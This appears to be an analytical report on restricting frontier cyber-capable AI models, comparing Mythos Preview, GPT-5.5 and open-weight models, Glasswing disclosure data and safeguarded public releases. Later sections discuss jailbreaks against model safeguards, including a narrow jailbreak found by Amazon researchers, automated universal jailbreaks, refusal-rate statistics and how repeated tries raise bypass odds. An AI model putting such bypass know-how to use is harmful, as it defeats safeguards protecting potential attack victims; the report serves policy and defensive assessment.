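The British and American results disagree mainly because they measure different skills. In CAISI's own capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5.5 again scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview leads when a model has to build a difficult exploit for real software. In ExploitGym, a second exploit test, it exploited 157 of 898 real flaws, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5 (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

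Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two further reasons for the confusion. Many of the tests first used to compare the models were too easy for either to outperform the other. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members got a stronger one. AISI tested a newer version in May. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

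Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability (range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (range 1 to 5). The ranges overlap, so Mythos Preview's true lead over GPT-5.5 could be small.

Epoch AI found less evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than the curl result. Still, an attacker without Mythos Preview probably misses out on more help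 with writing exploits than with finding flaws.

CAISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic place around their models before measuring what the models could do. An attacker with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account would have faced OpenAI's safeguards, so GPT-5.5 was a worse substitute in practice than its scores suggest.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months, as quoted earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's best model from four months earlier on short exercises, but on simulated networks it only matched one from nearly seven months earlier. A long attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the Anthropic models. It cost $1.19 with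 another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But it never produced an exploit that let attackers run any code they chose, which the leading American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The gap between the open-weight model and the American ones was widest in exploit building, as was the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

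*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's weights in August, after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal their saved passwords. This was easier than finding a new flaw because the model started from the fix.

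Anthropic itself concluded in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open-weight models. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 somewhat lower in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview.

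The latest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compared Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, with Anthropic's restricted model from June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it, so it may have been a worse substitute for Mythos 5 in exploit writing than the network results imply.

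| Task | Restricted model | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, July | Under 4 months |
| Building complete exploits | Mythos Preview, April | GLM-5.3, August | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacking three better-defended networks | Mythos 5, June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | About 5 months |

The table shows when an open-weight model could first do the task, not when one could do it as reliably as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, whereas Mythos Preview had succeeded three times and its newer version six times.

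A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a third to just over half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, which would have widened the gap for a while.

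The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete AISI's hardest network. Attackers who rely on open-weight models therefore have roughly the capabilities Anthropic was restricting in June, but not those OpenAI restricts now.

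There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too, and refused none of the dual-use biology requests.

### Can a better system make up for a weaker model?

Attackers use a model with other software, often called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. If most of an attacker's ability comes from that software, keeping people away from one model may achieve little.

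Riegler and colleagues tested this with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine security flaws in it. Their full pipeline combined several copies of the model with tools that searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program hand-made inputs designed to break it, and detected memory errors to confirm each crash. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

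Riegler and colleagues then removed the hand-made parts and left the model to work more or less alone. It caused none of the nine crashes. It pointed to two of the flawed lines but named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

Riegler and colleagues revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws, so its score may reflect tuning to that target. One early version scored 100% only because it was reading the answers from comments in the code. The researchers concede that the nine out of nine is not evidence of how the pipeline would perform on other software. Their argument rests on the difference between the two results, which shows that the score came from the pipeline and not the model.

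That is a good argument about how to read test scores, but it doesn't show that a weak model can replace Mythos. The small model contributed almost nothing, so the pipeline was close to an ordinary vulnerability scanner, which attackers had long before 2026. Riegler and colleagues also didn't vary the model's size, so their results don't show how much a better model would have added.

Better evidence comes from AgentFlow, a separate project that automatically searches for better scaffolds. Using an open-weight model, it found ten unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 AI chips for seven days. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $80,000, which a ransomware gang could afford but a teenager probably couldn't. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity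 AI* describes a smaller example. On one flaw-finding test, the security company Semgrep's own pipeline scored 53% to 61%, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep designed both the test and the pipeline, so we would expect its pipeline to do well.

Even a very good scaffold doesn't necessarily make the restricted model less valuable. If it doubles what an attacker can do with either GLM-5.3 or Mythos, Mythos keeps the same proportional advantage. The advantage shrinks only if the scaffold helps the weaker model more. This may happen with simple flaws that ordinary tools can check, but it is less likely when the model has to plan a long chain of steps.

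Scaffolds affect who benefits from a restriction. Riegler and colleagues accept that most attackers can't build a good scaffold, but argue that governments and organised criminals can, and that these are the attackers the policy is meant to stop. They also expect published scaffolds to spread to everyone else. They still consider restricting models necessary but not sufficient.

### What attackers are seen using

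On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the centre said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their methods weren't new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

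This is the best public evidence that attackers turn to substitutes, and the two it lists are the expected ones. The rise also began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, although the timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. The statement doesn't show how many of these attackers would have used Mythos if they could, and an attacker who breaks into companies through old, unpatched flaws has little use for a model that excels at new exploits.

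The absence of new methods could mean that restriction worked, and that attackers with a better model would have used new exploits. It could equally mean that they didn't need any. The centre would also find a skilled group with new exploits harder to notice than a crowd of noisy amateurs, so its statement may describe common attackers better than dangerous ones.

Evidence on the more capable groups is thinner. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Google also suspects that a China-linked group ran open-weight models on hijacked servers. So many serious software flaws became public in October that people called it "Black October". This led Lambert to re-examine his view of open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).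 But the publication of these flaws doesn't show that attackers used them, and defenders with access to restricted models may have found many of them.

### How often displacement happens elsewhere

Other attempts to keep criminals away from a tool give some idea of how many switch to another. The closest parallel to vetting is a rule that China's domain registry introduced in December 2009, which required identity papers and a business licence from anyone registering a website address ending in .cn. Spammers had been buying these addresses in bulk. *On the Effects of Registrar-Level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) compared registration records with samples of spam and found that spammers largely moved from .cn to Russia's .ru. The check worked for .cn addresses, but Russian ones were just as useful to spammers and easy to buy.

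Police action against booters, sites that knock websites offline for a fee, had more effect, at least briefly. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that an FBI operation in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger campaign that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the overall effect lasted six weeks at most.

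Most customers of these sites can't carry out such attacks themselves, which is probably why a small inconvenience put some of them off. Low-skill users of AI may react the same way when a model refuses their requests or becomes unavailable. But the market recovered even though police were making arrests, which Anthropic can't do, as well as closing sites.

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite in 27%, where crime fell beyond the place or type of crime that the measure targeted. These are shares of observations, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented burglaries happened elsewhere. Researchers also tend to look for displacement nearby and can miss it further away.

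Once a good substitute exists, AI misuse is likely to move elsewhere more completely than burglary does, as spam did. A burglar put off by a well-lit street has to travel, learn a new area and accept a new risk, while someone refused access to Mythos can download GLM-5.3 the same afternoon. Until there is a good substitute, some attackers will go without.

Attackers can also switch targets instead of tools. Mosk found such a shift among researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. After Glasswing members began searching their own code with Mythos Preview, outside researchers who had specialised in that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They were just as active as before. Criminals who look for easy flaws have the same reason to move to companies without Mythos, though Mosk's result doesn't show that they have.

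### Which attackers lose most, and for how long

Restriction most hinders attackers who want new exploits but can't write them and can't steal or buy access. This group includes many ordinary criminals and some smaller gangs. For Mythos Preview, they had to wait about four to five months for a comparable open-weight model, or less if they could get GPT-5.5 to help despite its safeguards. If the extra harm from a model built up evenly over a year, a five-month wait would prevent about 42% of the extra harm this group would otherwise cause that year.

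If developers keep restricting their best models and the lag stays at about five months, these attackers will stay about five months behind, but their capabilities will keep growing.

Well-funded gangs lose less from a restriction, because they can pay for computing and for people to build a good scaffold. Intelligence services probably lose least, because they employ their own exploit writers and are the most likely to get into the restricted model itself. A restriction mostly makes their work slower and more expensive. Attackers who rely on stolen passwords and old software flaws also lose almost nothing, since cheap open models already do what they need.

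## Did the months of restricted access help defenders?

Restricting Mythos Preview delayed attackers who had no other way to get access by about four to five months, until a comparable open-weight model appeared. That delay protects people only if defenders used it to fix software. Large technology companies found and disclosed many more flaws than before, and fixed the ones they disclosed as quickly as they had previously. But there is no good evidence yet that attacks fell. Volunteers often maintain open-source software, and reports of flaws there have piled up much faster than fixes.

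### What the Glasswing study compared

The most detailed evidence is a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk followed 13 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker TP-Link. Anthropic's ownership rule denied them access throughout. Adding nine Russian firms made no difference, because they had only ten recorded flaws in the period. As a check, Mosk also compared the 13 organisations with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but only up to May, because some may have joined Glasswing in June.

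The data were public records of about 177,000 software flaws, nearly all from the CVE catalogue. Mosk measured how much each group's monthly disclosures changed after access began and compared the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that without Glasswing the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate, though the groups don't have to start out alike.

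### More flaws found, and no slower fixes

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 flaws a month for the average firm, which had previously disclosed 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, roughly doubled, so the increase wasn't limited to the bugs that AI finds most easily.

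The firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. A software maker usually reserves a catalogue number once it has confirmed a flaw. The Glasswing firms' median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22.

Mosk measured the speed of fixes in two ways. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the fix came out. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. Neither measure covers flaws that are still secret and unfixed.

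### Why a falling share doesn't mean fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the 13 firms together still disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, the same number as before the launch.

An invented example shows why the two results support different claims.

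| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| After: defenders find 150 flaws that attackers weren't using | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| After: defenders also fix one flaw before attackers can use it | 250 | 1 | 0.4% |

In the second row, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use falls by 60%, but the number they use stays the same. Defenders stop an attack only in the third row. A lower share with an unchanged number is evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, which is reassuring because attackers can learn where to look from a published flaw. Mosk would need a drop in that number to show that access reduced attacks.

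Mosk's data look like the second row. Access may still have prevented some attacks, because without it attackers might have exploited more flaws than before. Any benefit may also come later, since before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The numbers are also small, so the estimate for flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%.

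The fall in the share is itself uncertain. It is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

The share of disclosed flaws known to be exploited is falling across the software industry, not just at companies with Mythos. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses data from the security company VulnCheck to compare the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Disclosures rose by 45%, but the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. About 200 flaws became known as exploited within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

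### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic hand-picked the 13 organisations, and they differ from the Chinese firms in more ways than access to one model. Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much looking for them.

One of Mosk's own checks supports this. The Chinese firms couldn't use any Claude model, so the main comparison also includes the benefit of Claude Opus 4.6, which went on general sale in February. When Mosk separates the two, the increase linked to Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to about 63%. The lower figure probably understates Mythos Preview's effect, because the partners were already using it in March and this check attributes the March increase to Opus.

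The records of who found each flaw also suggest that Mythos caused only part of the rise. At the average Glasswing firm, the number of flaws credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that access helped. But that increase accounts for only a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 a month to 54, and most outsiders didn't have Mythos, though some may have worked for another Glasswing member. Public AI tools and greater interest in bug-hunting presumably explain much of the rest.

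Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, well below the 120% figure, but this comparison covers only April and May. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months of access, at about 27% and then 68%, so the shorter period may explain most of the difference.

At least one of the 26 firms also had the model. Mosk counts Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, as a company without access, but Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, as a partner, had found 2,000 bugs. Yet Cloudflare published no CVE records in April or May. A company that runs software on its own servers can often fix a flaw without telling anyone. JPMorganChase had no published flaws in the whole period, so the study can't show what its access achieved. Disclosures therefore miss some of the benefit, but they can also overstate it, because a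 fix protects only the people who install it and Mosk has no data on installation.

China's disclosure rules are a less serious problem. Companies there must report flaws to the government within two days and may not share details with most foreign organisations. These rules date from 2021, so they would distort the comparison only if China had tightened them around April 2026. Mosk found no sign of that. Chinese firms published about 62 of their own flaws a month after the launch, up from 46 before it.

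Even a perfect version of this study would measure what defenders gained from access, not how much misuse Anthropic prevented by excluding everyone else. The same attackers can target both Microsoft and Huawei, so withholding Mythos from those attackers protects both companies, and that effect largely cancels out when Mosk compares the two groups. The study also can't show whether defenders would have done better or worse under a public release, which would also have given the Glasswing firms the model.

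### Ten thousand severe flaws and a queue for fixes

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their first weeks with Mythos Preview. It gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. Mozilla, one of the partners, reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that fixes partners quietly make to their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public ledger. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say what share of the 10,000 flaws remains unfixed.

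The information is better for open-source software, which Anthropic has been scanning itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws, running totals | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
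| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. But some reports will never need a patch. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

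VulnCheck makes the record look worse by comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Those findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The 217 fixes are only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while its dashboard reports 629 patches. VulnCheck is right that the ledger and the dashboard don't match, and Anthropic should explain why. But even with 629 patches, seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch after seven months.

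The word "severe" also needs some caution. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same open-source flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the partners' count of 10,000 flaws rests on the model's own ratings. If it does, the true number of severe flaws could be much lower. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to having to take such figures on trust. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

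Finding flaws is now easier than reproducing them, reporting them, and designing and testing fixes. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to slow down. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

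This doesn't contradict Mosk's finding that fixes came no slower. Microsoft and Google pay people to fix their code, whereas a volunteer may maintain a widely used program in their spare time. Mosk also suggests that the companies' capacity may be limiting how many flaws they disclose, since 36 extra disclosures a month from each of 13 firms comes to only about 470 a month.

Slow patching reduces the value of defenders' head start. Garrity reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed only 421 patched open-source flaws in about early September, shortly after an open-weight model could build complete exploits. An attacker with that model could look for the thousands of flaws still unpatched. In July, the White House announced a clearing house to sort AI-found flaws and pass them to defenders, but Commey notes that the announcement included no results on how quickly anyone fixed them.

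### What the restriction cost other defenders

Outside researchers found 57% fewer flaws in Glasswing firms' code, which had been one of the best places for them to look. For the 981 researchers who had mostly worked on that code, the fall amounts to only about one fewer flaw each every two years. Part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025, and Mosk has no data on whether the researchers earned less. Glasswing also benefited firms outside it, because these researchers turned to their code.

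Researchers face a bigger threat from the flood of AI-written bug reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports, cites a notice that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source reward programme on 1 October. It also found that reports of AI-discovered bugs get less follow-up. The flood came from models anyone could use, so restricting Mythos didn't cause it.

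Chinese and Russian firms fell behind in relative terms. Chinese firms' disclosures rose from about 157 flaws a month to 193, but the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose much faster. The lag also harms people outside China. Mosk found that the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals infect in large numbers and combine into networks. If a family in Spain owns one of these routers, criminals can use it to attack a company anywhere.

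Allied countries also had to wait. In a POLITICO survey of eight European cybersecurity agencies, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the exclusion a rational response to European regulation, a shortage of AI expertise and American distrust of allies. Even if that is right, it doesn't help a European hospital that attackers target. Anthropic's June expansion to more than 15 countries reduced the problem, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that another government's export decision can still take access away, as one did later in June.

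### The case for wider access, and the reply

Anthropic accepts much of the case for wider access. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A company knows its own code, can scan private code that outsiders can't, and can fix the flaws it finds without waiting for a volunteer. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used it with a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By November, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a third as many from Anthropic's reports.

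Anthropic replied that safeguards weren't ready. Landolt and colleagues' model of the race between attackers and defenders also suggests that giving both sides the same AI model on the same day would favour attackers at first. If fixes are the bottleneck, giving more people Mythos could simply add reports to the queue, many of them duplicates.

The reply is a strong argument against giving everyone unrestricted access, but a weak one against admitting more people who fix code. Another bug-hunter lengthens the queue, but a maintainer who uses the model to write and test patches shortens it. Anthropic moved in this direction in August, when it let business customers run Claude Security on Mythos 5 and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching. Starting both in April would have made better use of the restricted months.

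## Is safeguarded public release safer than restricted access?

Anthropic and OpenAI now combine the two approaches by selling the public their strongest models with safeguards and giving vetted users versions that refuse less. Recent tests suggest that the public versions' safeguards have become much harder to bypass. The tests don't show how much dangerous help attackers still get, so nobody can yet say whether safeguards or restricted access leads to less harm.

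### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, use the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 sends risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already publicly available. An attacker whose request triggers the safeguards therefore gets no better answer than they could have got before the launch. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

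Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other public models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
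| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow, with some mistakes |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifiers may only get the model to do routine work.

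Anthropic lifts some of the blocks for approved users of Mythos, an arrangement it kept with version 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore seem to have little effect on most of the public's scientific work. For hacking, Anthropic's comparison gives only the Mythos score.

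OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that watch the conversation, and later detection of abuse. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities from the first small group of testers to Daybreak Blue members. It also tightens the safeguards for accounts it considers high-risk, so the model refuses a broader range of their requests.

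### What testers have found

Before Fable 5 launched, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours testing it in a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reports that they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. This is good evidence that Fable 5 resists casual attempts, but weaker evidence that it would resist a government, which could put in 1,000 hours in a week with 25 full-time staff. An attacker may also need only a jailbreak that works for one task.

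Researchers at Amazon found a narrow jailbreak within days. Fable 5 had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code to demonstrate the flaw. The researchers' report led to the government's June directive against both models. Anthropic then gave the same demonstration task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

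The US government's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Its account of their verdict doesn't include a failure rate. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days by then.

In February, AISI announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. This was four months before Fable 5, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 would fail, but it does suggest that attackers won't always need long hours of manual work. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

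OpenAI reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

### Why a refusal rate isn't the pass-through

None of these results gives s, the share of a model's dangerous uplift that attackers still extract from the public version. To measure s, skilled testers could attempt the same hacking tasks with the best substitute, with the public version and with the safeguards off. Then

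s = (public version − substitute) / (safeguards off − substitute)

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides rough values for two of the three scores, if GPT-5.6 Sol stands in for the substitute and Astra's result represents its full ability. On CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol succeeded 27% of the time and Astra 59%. Nobody appears to have published the third score, the success rate of testers who had to work around Astra's public safeguards. If it were 35%, a number made up for illustration, s would be (35 − 27)/(59 − 27), or 25%.

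An 8.5% failure rate could correspond to a very high or a very low s, depending on what the attacker needs. The following figures treat every request as independent:

| What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One answer, with one try | 8.5% |
| One answer, with ten tries | 59% |
| Five answers in a row, with one try at each | About 1 in 225,000 |
| Five answers in a row, with ten tries at each | 7% |

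Real requests aren't independent, since a good jailbreak may work every time while a bad one never does, and an attacker who keeps trying may lose the account. OpenAI also chose the test requests, so a new technique might work better than the ones it already knew about. But OpenAI's classifiers may catch some of what the model fails to refuse.

An answer that gets past a model's safeguards may also be useless. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated attacks to each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often scored neatly structured refusals as cooperation. For GPT-4o, the judge scored 61% of the attacks as successful, and the researcher 46%. Only one person checked the answers, and two automated graders with a looser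 standard counted 5% and 12% of Claude's as harmful. Still, the comparison shows that a jailbreak success rate can overstate harm much more for one model than for another.

### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

In July, after the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

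- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different hacking tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If it scores zero on the first, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a level that reviewers may raise but not lower.

The first measure is close to D, the model's advantage over the best substitute. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would also score CJS-0, since other public models could do the same work.

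Riegler and colleagues explain that the substitute has to produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with comparable supporting software and no extra expert help. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a bypass by showing that a specialist with a weaker model can eventually do the same.

The scale is much more informative than a refusal rate, but it has two weaknesses. Its baseline moves, so it can miss many small advances adding up. It also gives fewer points to a secret technique, although an intelligence agency might be able to use a technique for longest by keeping it secret. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software. But the draft leaves that to their judgment, and Riegler and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the scale will become a standard independent of any one company.

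### What an attacker would gain if the barrier failed

The results of AISI's test of Astra, published in December 2026, give some idea of how much depends on these barriers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the test's simulated company network, Zero Energy, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

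| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so a well-run company would probably be harder to break into. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

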